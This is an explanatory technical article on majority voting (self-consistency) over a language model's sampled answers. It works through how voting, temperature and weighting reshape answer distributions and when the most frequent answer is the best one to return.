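# Majority voting over a language model's sampled outputs: effects on preferences, randomness and hedging

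## Sampling, voting and three reasons for varied answers

Majority voting means asking a language model the same question several times and returning the most common answer. The method relies on the model's answers varying between attempts and, on a problem with one correct answer, on the correct one often being the most common. Researchers usually call it self-consistency, and they developed it on school mathematics and similar tests. People also ask language models for things that have no single correct answer, such as a random pick or an estimate of what the public thinks, and ask factual questions that the evidence doesn't settle. In those cases the variety may be part of what the user wanted, but a vote still returns only one answer.

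### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-service program whose next token is one of four actions. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request. The formula turns these into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

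Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so here it would look up the order every time. Under sampling, it uses a pseudo-random number to choose among tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and escalate the case in about 20.

A setting called temperature controls how much room the less likely tokens get. The program divides every score by the temperature $T$ before it computes the probabilities, so that token $i$, with score $z_i$, has the probability

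$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and moves probability towards the top token. A high one shrinks them. For the four customer-service actions the effect is large:

| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
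| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

As $T$ approaches zero, the top token takes all of the probability and sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Each token drawn is added to the text from which the model computes the next scores, so a different draw near the start can lead to different reasoning and a different conclusion. A sample is one complete output drawn this way, and two samples from the same prompt may differ.

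Setting the temperature to zero doesn't quite eliminate the variation in practice. Computers round when they add, so the order of a long sum can change its last digits, and in the fast routines on a busy server, that order depends partly on how many requests are processed together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this tiny difference can swap the ranking of two tokens with nearly tied scores, after which the two texts diverge.

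Anthropic no longer lets users set the temperature on some Claude models. On Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a request with any temperature other than the default returns an error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave the setting out. Users of these models get whatever spread of answers the default produces, but they can still sample repeatedly and take a vote.

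### Many chains of reasoning, one answer

A model that works through a problem in writing, in what researchers call a chain of thought, can reach the same answer by many routes. For a vote only the endpoint counts. The answer distribution of a prompt is the probability of each final answer, summed over all the reasoning that could lead to it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is a final answer and $r$ is a chain of reasoning. The mode of this distribution is the most probable answer.

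The mode can differ from the answer that the likeliest chain reaches. Suppose the likeliest chain has a probability of 0.10 and ends in 40, thirty other chains have a probability of 0.02 each and end in 25, and the remaining 0.30 is spread over other answers. The mode is then 25, with a total probability of 0.60.

Something like this may explain an example in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), by Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google. The task is to find the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains of thought reached the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. Lowering the temperature would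 push the model towards the greedy answer, 40, whereas a vote would give 25 if those two samples are typical. So a lower temperature and a vote can both concentrate a model's output, but on different answers, because temperature affects the choice of each token and the vote counts only final answers.

### Self-consistency

Wang and colleagues built their method on this summing over chains. A program sends the model a prompt that invites written reasoning and draws $N$ samples at a temperature above zero. From each sample it extracts the final answer. (The prompts in the original experiments led the model to finish with "The answer is", and for arithmetic the program took the first number after those words.) It then sets the reasoning aside, counts the answers and returns the one with the highest count:

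$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. An answer can win without getting more than half the votes, so this is strictly a plurality vote, though nearly everyone calls it a "majority vote".

The method needs no extra training and no second model to judge the answers. The 2022 experiments used 40 samples per question and averaged the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, PaLM-540B's accuracy rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with majority voting. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten samples.

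Using a version of GPT-3, Wang and colleagues compared majority voting with taking the answer of the most probable sample, with the same number of samples for each method. Taking the most probable sample's answer improved on greedy decoding by much less than voting did. Agreement between samples therefore gave information about correctness beyond any one sample's probability.

But majority voting counts only the final answers, so the reasoning behind the winning answer may contain errors. One test question was whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. One sampled chain of reasoning reached the correct answer, no, but used slightly wrong populations for Albany, Georgia and Albany, New York.

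Voting also needs final answers that can match. Numbers, multiple-choice options and yes-or-no answers can, but two essays will almost never be identical. The original method therefore covers only problems with a fixed set of answers, although its inventors thought it would extend to free text if someone defined a good measure of whether two texts agree.

Four years later, self-consistency is still standard. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) calls it "the most widely used parallel selection strategy", meaning the most common way to choose among answers that a model produces side by side. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the vote as its baseline and scores other methods by how many of the vote's wrong answers they correct and how many of its right answers they make wrong. Self-consistency is used enough that the computation it requires matters, and *When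 Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) sorts the methods for reducing that computation into three families, one of which stops drawing samples once the leading answer looks stable.

### Error, and variation that somebody wanted

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the most common answer tends to be right because correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. Where that holds, the minority answers are errors, and voting discards them.

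The result of a vote depends on the model's whole distribution of answers, not just on its accuracy on single samples. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) calculates how often a vote among nine samples is right when they are drawn at random from a pool of 20, eight of them correct. If the 12 wrong samples all give different answers, the vote is right 97.8% of the time. If they all give the same wrong answer, it is right 20.5% of the time. The share of correct samples in the pool is 40% in both cases.

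This reasoning assumes that a question has one right answer and that any other answer is a mistake. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that whether variation in a model's output is good or bad depends on the task. A model should give the same answer every time it is asked for the capital of France, but other requests call for varied answers. Three kinds of these requests matter most for voting because their answers are short enough to count.

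The simplest reason for varied answers is that the user asked for a random choice. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, use the term "probabilistic instruction following" for tasks in which each option has a set probability and the model succeeds if its choices over many runs match those probabilities. One example is a fair coin toss, where a single reply of "heads" is neither right nor wrong. Another is choosing a move in a game where a predictable player loses.

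Voting can help when a question about a coin has a correct answer. One of the 2022 tests started with a coin lying heads up and asked whether it was still heads up after a few flips, and voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 88.2% to 91.2%. If a model were asked to toss a coin itself and its tosses were exactly fair, a vote over an odd number of samples would still return heads half the time, and the extra samples would only use more compute. But Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a coin flip 200 times and got heads 85% of the time. At that rate, a vote over nine samples would increase the bias, returning heads 99.4% of the time.

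A model's answers can also vary because people's preferences do. Suppose a town can fund either a library or a swimming pool, and 60% of residents want the library. A model standing in for residents in a mock survey gives the two answers in the same proportions, a property researchers call distributional pluralism. Each sample then reports what a real share of the town wants. A majority vote over 101 samples returns "library" about 98% of the time, and that result leaves out the 40% who want the pool. The majority's choice may be all the town needs to decide what to build, but it describes local opinion poorly.

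A model's answers should also vary less when it serves one person whose wishes it knows. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models often offer too few of the valid answers to a question, but it makes an exception for a reader who asks for a book and specifies the language, genre and purpose. That reader may want a short list of similar suggestions.

Doubt about a fact is harder to classify, because the question has one true answer, as a mathematics problem does. Misaki and Akiba distinguish such doubt from random choice on this basis. A random choice has several acceptable answers, whereas calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, concerns questions with one. Suppose that records disagree on whether a minor painter was born in 1612 or 1614, and that the evidence favours 1612 by seven to three. A model whose samples followed the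 evidence would answer 1612 seven times in ten. A single sample would then be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and a vote over many samples would be right 70% of the time. The vote is more accurate, but it returns only "1612", with no sign that the date is uncertain.

A program can keep some of that sign of doubt by reporting the vote share, the fraction of samples that gave the winning answer. Wang and colleagues found on GSM8K that accuracy was higher where this fraction was higher. If the doubt is in the wording instead ("probably 1612"), the step that extracts the answer may remove it before the votes are counted.

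Majority voting treats these cases identically. If six samples give one answer and four give another, it returns the first, whether the split comes from a model that gets a sum wrong 40% of the time, a weighted random draw, a divided public or an unsettled fact. Whoever runs the vote needs information beyond the counts to tell which case applies.

A single request can also mix them. Dhingra gives the example of a patient who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The patient needs the same safe dosages and drug interactions in every reply, but also a range of treatments to consider. A program that extracted one recommended treatment from each sample and took a majority vote would guard against the occasional dangerous suggestion, but it would also hide all but one of the reasonable treatments.

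Some of the variety is lost before any vote takes place. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to return one option with a probability of 70% and another with 30%, all 200 calls returned the first, which left no variety for a vote to remove. This effect differs between models and languages. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports several models whose coin tosses were close to even in one language and nearly all the same in another.

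Voting may remove wanted variation as well as error. Few experiments test this directly by voting over outputs that should vary. Most measure single draws, as Jang and colleagues did, so the effect of a vote has to be calculated from those draws, like the 99.4% for heads.

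## What a vote does to a distribution

A vote over several samples has its own answer distribution. If a program repeats the vote many times, with $N$ fresh samples each time, the proportions of winning answers differ from those of single samples. When the samples are independent draws from a known distribution, we can calculate the new proportions without running the model.

### Two possible answers

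Suppose a model answers A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. In a vote over an odd number of samples, A wins if more than half of them give it, which happens with probability

$$W_N(p) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

Here $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ of the $N$ samples answer A. With three samples and $p = 0.6$, all three answer A with probability 0.216 and exactly two do with probability 0.432, so A wins the vote with probability 0.648. The table shows how often A wins for other values of $p$ and $N$.

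| Samples in the vote | p = 0.55 | p = 0.60 | p = 0.70 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.90 | over 0.99 |
| 15 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 101 | 0.84 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

A majority vote over a handful of samples only partly sharpens the distribution. When A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, B still wins the vote 21% of the time with 15 samples, and about 2% of the time with 101.

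An even number of samples can produce a tie. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) works through the same case of $p = 0.6$ and breaks ties at random. Under this rule, when only two answers are possible, an even number of samples does exactly as well as the odd number just below it. With two samples, A wins outright with probability 0.36 and wins half of the ties, which occur with probability 0.48. Its total is 0.60, the same as with one sample.

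Total variation distance measures how far the vote has moved the distribution. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, ranging from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. For $p = 0.6$, the distance between the model's distribution and the vote's is 0.05 at three samples, 0.19 at 15 and 0.38 at 101. It approaches 0.40, the probability that the model gave to B. For any number of possible answers, the limit is one minus the probability of the model's most likely answer, so a vote over enough samples distorts a distribution most when the answers were most evenly spread.

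These figures apply to one prompt at a time. A model that answers "yes" to 60% of the items on a ten-item questionnaire might always say "yes" to the same six items and "no" to the other four. A vote on each item would then change nothing.

The figures also depend on the samples being independent. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) notes that correlated calls to a model weaken the effect of voting, and gives shared randomness and caching as examples of non-independent sampling. Suppose that in one majority vote out of five, a server answers all $N$ requests with a saved copy of a single response. Each of those votes is equivalent to a single draw, so an answer with a probability of 0.6 wins at most 92% of majority votes overall (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1), however large $N$ is.

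### Three or more answers

With three possible answers, a vote can tie even when $N$ is odd. If a model answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then in a vote over three samples, A gets at least two with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.216 and C with probability 0.104. The three samples all differ with probability 0.18, and a random tie-break gives each answer a third of that. The vote therefore returns A, B and C with probabilities of 0.560, 0.276 and 0.164.

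Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, write the general case as a sum over every possible tally of $N$ votes. If $k$ answers have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, a tally of $x_1, \dots, x_k$ votes occurs with probability

$$\frac{N!}{x_1! \cdots x_k!}\; p_1^{x_1} \cdots p_k^{x_k}$$

The exact chance of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all tallies in which the mode does not finish strictly ahead. This counts every tie as a failure, so the chance in the example above is 0.50 rather than 0.44. A computer can do the sum efficiently for up to about 50 samples. Beyond that, there are too many tallies.

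A vote over a few samples can make a close second answer more likely. If three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22, a vote over three samples returns them with probabilities of 0.419, 0.390 and 0.191, so the first two both gain probability from the third. With more samples, the second answer loses this gain and eventually almost all of its probability, but this takes a great many samples because 0.40 and 0.38 are so close.

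### How fast the vote settles

As the number of samples $N$ grows, the fraction of samples that give each answer approaches that answer's probability. If one answer is more probable than every other, the probability that the vote returns it tends to one. Every other answer's probability of winning the vote tends to zero, even if it was only slightly less probable to begin with. If two answers tie exactly for first place, the vote returns each about half the time, even when $N$ is large.

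As the number of samples grows, the full list of counts becomes a better estimate of the model's answer distribution, but the single answer that the program returns can carry less information about that distribution. The information is lost at the last step, when the program discards the counts.

With more samples, the vote converges on the model's mode, its most probable answer, which may be wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes this point about high-confidence votes, noting that when a wrong answer is the mode, further samples make that answer more stable.

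The speed depends on the probabilities of the top two answers, $p_1$ and $p_2$. To see how, give each sample a score of +1 if it gives the leading answer, −1 if it gives the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and call the total $S$. The runner-up ties or beats the leader exactly when $S$ is zero or less. For any positive number $t$, the quantity $e^{-tS}$ is at least 1 in those cases and positive in all others, so its average is at least as large as their probability. Because the samples are independent, the average is a product of $N$ equal factors:

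$$P(S \le 0) \le \left(p_1 e^{-t} + p_2 e^{t} + 1 - p_1 - p_2\right)^N$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $e^t = \sqrt{p_1/p_2}$, and it then simplifies to

$$P(S \le 0) \le \left(1 - (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2\right)^N$$

With several rivals, adding one such term for each gives an upper bound on the chance that any of them ties or beats the leader. The bound is loose for a particular $N$. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and 101 samples, it gives 12.7%, but the true figure is 2.1%. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan proved, however, that the exponential rate is exact. Each extra sample multiplies the chance of missing the mode by the factor in the large brackets, apart from corrections that matter less as $N$ grows.

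Because of the square roots, the sizes of the two answers' probabilities matter as well as the gap between them. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 differ by ten percentage points, and so do 0.15 and 0.05, but the chance of a tie or an upset shrinks at more than five times the rate per sample for the second pair. Most samples in that case give neither answer, so the difference between their vote counts fluctuates less.

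Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, call $(\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2$ the margin. They estimated it for each question from 100 samples and measured how fast the chance of missing the mode fell as the vote included more samples. The correlation between the margin and this rate was between 0.86 and 1.00 across four pairings of a model with a set of test questions. The arithmetic predicts this for independent samples, so the result mostly confirms that repeated calls to these models behave like independent draws.

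Near-ties take so long because the margin shrinks with the square of the gap. For a small gap it is close to

$$\frac{(p_1 - p_2)^2}{2(p_1 + p_2)}$$

so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. An answer at 0.60 against 0.40 wins 95% of votes once there are about 70 samples. An answer at 0.51 against 0.49 needs about 6,800, and with 101 samples it wins only 58% of the time. A vote over the numbers of samples that people actually use, such as the 40 in the original experiments, would therefore leave an almost even split almost even.

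Across a set of questions, most of those that remain unsettled are near-ties. If the gaps in probability between the top two answers were spread evenly from zero upwards, the questions still unsettled after $N$ samples would be roughly those with a gap below $1/\sqrt{N}$. Their share would therefore shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, even though the chance of error on each question falls exponentially. Feng and colleagues derived this rate for a broad family of question sets and found that the gaps in real test sets had a similar distribution.

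In practice nobody knows $p_1$ and $p_2$ in advance. A program can watch the counts and stop when the leader seems safe, but it then gets many chances to be fooled by a lucky streak. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan designed a stopping rule that allows for this. After each sample it tests whether the leader is ahead of the runner-up and also ahead of all the remaining answers combined, and it keeps the chance of stopping on anything but the mode below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. The number of samples it needs is roughly

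$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a limit of 5%, that is about 150 samples. In a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could generate at most 100 samples per question, and the limit was 10%. The rule used 75 samples on average, and the vote was right on 62.2% of questions, the same as with all 100 samples.

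Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler test in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*. They treat the leading answer as the likely mode when its share of the samples exceeds the runner-up's by at least $1.16/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.18 for 40 samples. This threshold is probably too low in close two-way contests. The derivation assumes that the two counts vary independently, but if only two answers occur, each extra vote for one is one fewer for the other. The gap then fluctuates more, and a test at the same 5% level needs a gap of about $1.64/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.26 for 40 samples.

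### Comparison with raising probabilities to a power

Another way to sharpen a distribution is to raise every probability to a power $\alpha$ greater than one and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

$$q_\alpha(a) = \frac{p(a)^\alpha}{\sum_b p(b)^\alpha}$$

When an answer is a single token, lowering the temperature to $T$ raises each answer's probability to the power $\alpha = 1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 have odds of 1.5 to 1, which become $1.5^\alpha$ to 1. A majority vote over 15 samples gives odds of about 3.7 to 1, equivalent to an exponent of about 3.2, or a temperature of about 0.31. For the same two answers, the equivalent exponent is 1.5 for three samples, 1.9 for five and about 9.5 for 101.

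No single exponent reproduces the effect of a vote on every distribution. A vote over 15 samples boosts an answer that starts at 0.55 as much as an exponent of 3.2 would, and one that starts at 0.9 as much as an exponent of 4.7 would. Both methods converge on the mode, but an exponent gives finer control over how much spread to keep.

The match with temperature also fails when the model reasons before it answers, because temperature can then change which answer is most likely. Li and colleagues found that on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, raising the temperature made single samples less accurate but tended to make a vote over enough samples more accurate. The vote's accuracy often peaked near a temperature of 1. With few samples, the best temperature was lower. Lower temperatures concentrate the answers, so the vote settles with fewer samples, though possibly on a worse answer.

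Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, sum the probabilities of all the reasoning that leads to each answer, then raise each total to a power. They contrast this with power sampling, an existing method that raises the probability of each complete text, reasoning included, to a power. The two methods can favour different answers. Suppose one chain of reasoning has a probability of 0.10 and ends in 40, while thirty chains, each with a probability of 0.02, end in 25. Cubing the probability of each chain gives 0.001 for 40 and 30 × 0.000008 = 0.00024 for 25, so 40 becomes about four times as likely as 25. Marginal sharpening adds before cubing, which gives 0.001 for 40 and 0.6³ = 0.216 for 25.

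When the exponent is a whole number $K$, a program can sample exactly from the sharpened distribution by drawing $K$ independent samples, returning their answer if they all agree, and otherwise discarding them and starting again. This works because the probability that all $K$ samples give the answer $a$ is $p(a)^K$. For three samples and answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, requiring unanimity gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, which is much sharper than the 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16 from a three-sample vote.

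Waiting for unanimity would be impractical for long answers, so Arzhantsev and colleagues use an approximation. The model first writes several chains of reasoning, then one final answer, token by token. At each step, the program multiplies together the probabilities of each possible next token after each chain, so a token scores well if it is likely after every chain and badly if any one chain rules it out. The program can also use several groups of chains, adding up their products and giving more weight to groups that fit the answer so far. The approximation ignores how the choice of a token affects what can follow it. The researchers tested a correction for this, which needs more computation, on a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench. For 62 problems, the model produced usable programs both with and without the correction. The two programs were identical for 41 of these problems,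 and for the rest they differed only in names, imports or how they wrote the same logic.

Marginal sharpening did about as well as voting on mathematics and better on code. With 32 chains per problem, the model Qwen3-8B solved 93.2% of MATH-500 by majority vote and 92.4% or 92.8% by marginal sharpening, depending on how the chains were grouped. On LiveCodeBench it solved 30.9% by majority vote and 34.3% or 34.9% by marginal sharpening. With the smaller Qwen3-4B and the longest outputs tested, power sampling took 115 minutes per problem, while marginal sharpening took three.

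These experiments aimed for accuracy, and some used an exponent as high as 32. An exact power of 32 would turn a 60–40 split into odds of more than 400,000 to 1, leaving no more variety than a very large vote. A smaller exponent would leave more variety.

### Which outputs count as the same answer

The vote did little for the programming problems because two programs are rarely identical. On LiveCodeBench, it raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 29.6% for single samples to 30.9%. If no two outputs match, each has one vote and a random tie-break picks one of them, so the distribution of outputs is the same as without a vote. Whether a vote sharpens the distribution therefore depends on which outputs are counted as the same.

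That decision can also change the winner. Suppose a model recommends a treatment for an injury, and its answers are surgery with a probability of 0.40, one drug with 0.35 and another drug with 0.25. If the program counts these as three answers, surgery is the most likely, and a large vote returns it nearly every time. If it counts both drugs as "medication", medication has a probability of 0.60 and wins instead. With only three samples, surgery wins 42% of the time when the drugs are counted separately and 35% when they are counted together. Counting them separately suits a patient who is choosing between particular treatments, while counting them together suits one who is deciding whether to have an operation.

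This effect is called vote splitting in elections, where similar candidates divide their supporters and a less popular rival wins. *Which Answers Agree?* proves that, for any number of samples, splitting a wrong answer into smaller groups never lowers the correct answer's chance of winning, and merging wrong answers never raises it. The proof depends only on the vote counts, so it applies equally to any popular answer, whether or not it is correct.

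Splitting affects real votes often enough to matter. *Which Answers Agree?* compares votes over nine samples with a stricter test, which requires the correct answer to have more than half the samples. Across 104 combinations of model and task, the correct answer won the vote more often than it passed the stricter test, by a median of 5.8 percentage points. In those extra cases, it won only because the wrong answers were divided.

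In mathematics it is usually clear which answers should be grouped together, since 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number, but the software still has to recognise the match. *Which Answers Agree?* compares two ways of reading the answers in outputs from the model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500. Nine-sample votes were right 54.9% of the time when a mathematical checker read the answers. A cruder rule that looked only for a final boxed expression found no usable answer in 36.5% of the outputs, and accuracy fell to 37.4%.

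A program can leave outputs with no usable answer out of the count or treat them all as one shared answer. On sets of questions where such outputs were rare, the choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On an older collection in which 22.6% of outputs were unusable, it changed accuracy by as much as 49 points, because the failures formed a large block that could win the vote. Refusals and replies of "it depends" pose the same problem in an opinion survey. They can win if the program gives them their own category, but discarding them excludes them from the result.

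### Weighted votes

Some programs give samples unequal influence. A weighted vote multiplies each sample by a score, such as the model's stated confidence or the rating of a reward model (a separate model trained to judge answers), and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of sample $i$. As $N$ grows, the total for an answer divided by $N$ approaches $p(a)\,\bar{w}(a)$, where $\bar{w}(a)$ is the average weight of the samples that give that answer. The vote therefore converges on the answer with the largest product of probability and average weight.

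As the number of samples grows, a weighted vote converges on the answer with the largest product of probability and average weight, which need not be the mode. If A has a probability of 0.6 and an average weight of 0.5, and B has a probability of 0.4 and an average weight of 0.9, the products are 0.30 and 0.36, so B wins. If both answers have the same average weight, the vote converges on the mode, as a plain vote does. When the weight is stated confidence, an answer expressed with doubt usually counts for less.

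Good weights can make a vote much more accurate. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* describes a hypothetical judge that always knows which answers are correct and gives them twice the weight of wrong ones. With two possible answers, the correct one then needs more than a third of the samples to win, instead of more than half. If each sample has a 0.6 probability of being correct, the accuracy of a five-sample vote rises from 68% to 91%. No real score is that reliable, but the example shows that a modest difference in weight can improve accuracy as much as many extra samples would.

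Weighting the votes does not restore the spread, however, because for large $N$ a weighted vote still returns one answer nearly every time. Someone could tune the weights so that two answers have exactly equal products of weight and probability, but chance would then split the wins about evenly, turning a model's original 60–40 division into 50–50. With any small error in the tuning, one of the two answers would win almost every large vote.

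Even a perfect score does not guarantee that the vote finds the best answer. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves this for votes weighted by an increasing function $w$ of a reward between 0 and 1. In the paper's setting, only the best answer has a reward of 1. The program draws $N$ samples and may submit up to $k$ different answers. Its regret is 1 minus the highest reward among the submitted answers, averaged over repeated runs.

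The theorem needs the best answer to be fairly rare. Its probability must be no more than

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2k\,w(1)/w(1/2)}$$

Under that condition, Di and colleagues construct a case in which the regret does not vanish even though the reward model is exactly right. The regret is at least a quarter whenever the number of samples, $N$, is at least $9\log(2k+2)$ divided by the best answer's probability.

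The construction is simple when the program submits one answer and the weight equals the reward. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.4, and a third answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The products of probability and weight are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, so a vote over many samples returns the mediocre answer, and the regret approaches one half. The theorem's bound applies from 125 samples onwards. By then the best answer is almost certain to be among the samples, and a program with exact rewards could find it by choosing the sample with the highest reward instead of voting.

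This last strategy is called best-of-N. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that, with unlimited samples, a plain vote is sure to be right only if the correct answer is the model's most likely one, whereas best-of-N only requires the model to give the correct answer sometimes. This assumes a judge that recognises correct answers. With an imperfect reward model, drawing more samples also raises the chance of finding a bad answer that the reward model overrates, and Di and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse as $N$ grows.

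The theorem about weighted votes shows only that, for any weighting of this kind, the vote fails on some distribution. It does not establish how common such distributions are, but a steeper weighting makes them rarer. If the weight is the tenth power of the reward, $w(1)$ is 1,024 times $w(1/2)$, and for a single submitted answer the theorem applies only when the best answer has a probability below about 1 in 2,000.

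Di and colleagues propose a compromise between a plain vote and Best-of-N. It drops every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold, then picks the highest-rated answer among the rest. They proved that its regret is as small as any method can guarantee in the worst case, up to a constant factor. On MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B, the compromise was right on up to 87.4% of problems, depending on the threshold, compared with 86.4% for the plain vote and 83.6% for Best-of-N. With enough samples and a fixed threshold, the compromise also settles on one answer, unless several tie for the highest rating.

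## When the most frequent answer is the right one to return

A majority vote over many samples returns the model's most probable answer. Whether that is the best answer to return depends on how bad each wrong answer would be and how accurate the model's probabilities are. The case for voting is strongest when a question has one correct answer and a near miss is no better than any other wrong answer.

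### Different penalties, different best answers

Suppose a reply earns one point if it is correct and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that the model's probabilities are accurate, so that answers with a probability of 0.4 turn out to be correct 40% of the time. Returning the answer $b$ then earns, on average,

$$1 \times p(b) + 0 \times (1 - p(b)) = p(b)$$

Returning the mode, the most probable answer, gives the highest expected score. Choosing randomly among several answers can't do better, because the expected score is then a weighted average of their probabilities.

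The probabilities don't even have to be accurate, as long as the correct answer is the most probable one.

The best answer to return depends on how errors are penalized. Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the answer with the smallest average penalty under the model's probabilities. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) shows that self-consistency is the special case in which the penalty is 0 for an exact match with the final answer and 1 otherwise.

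Suppose a model has to guess a customer's star rating from a product review that may be sarcastic. It assigns a probability of 0.40 to one star, 0.25 to four stars and 0.35 to five stars. The table compares three possible guesses.

| Guess | Chance of being exactly right | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mode) | 40% | 2.15 | 7.85 |
| 4 (the median) | 25% | 1.55 | 3.95 |
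| 3.15 (the mean) | 0% | 1.72 | 3.23 |

Each guess is the best one for a different column. For squared error, call the true rating $Y$ and the guess $v$. The average penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - v)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}[Y] - v)^2$$

The guess has no effect on the variance, and the other part is zero when $v$ is the mean. For absolute error, raising the guess slightly moves it closer to every higher rating and farther from every lower one by the same amount. Raising it therefore reduces the expected error until half of the probability lies on each side, which is the median. If the probability splits exactly in half between two ratings, any guess from one to the other does equally well, so *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) refers to "any median".

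*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) applies these rules to language models. On Amazon reviews, the mean of the model's distribution was often closer to the human rating than the mode was. *RELISH* (2026) reports that choosing the answer to suit the penalty beat both greedy decoding and self-consistency at rating sentiment and the similarity of two texts. But this method doesn't correct bad probabilities. *TRACT* (2025) warns that the mean can still be far off if the model was trained on the ratings as ordinary text, with no extra penalty for a larger miss.

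A forecaster therefore needs to know how errors will be penalized before choosing a number, as *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues. Someone who asks a model for "an estimate" usually hasn't specified the penalty.

Sometimes the user wants the probabilities themselves. A proper scoring rule is a way of grading stated probabilities under which honest ones do best on average. One example, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the answer that proves true and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. If the true probabilities are $p(a)$ and the program states $q(a)$, the average score is

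$$\sum_a (q(a) - p(a))^2 + 1 - \sum_a p(a)^2$$

Only the first sum depends on the program's output, and it is zero when $q$ equals $p$. For the sarcastic review, returning the full distribution scores about 0.66 on average, compared with 1.20 for returning one star with certainty. A reader can also work out the mode, median or mean from the full distribution.

### Guessing in proportion

Suppose the pump causes 70% of a machine's breakdowns and a valve causes the other 30%, and the two faults look the same from outside. A technician who always checks the pump first finds the fault on the first try in 70 breakdowns out of 100. A technician who starts with the pump on a random 70% of visits and with the valve on the rest does so in only 58, by the same calculation as for the painter born in 1612 or 1614.

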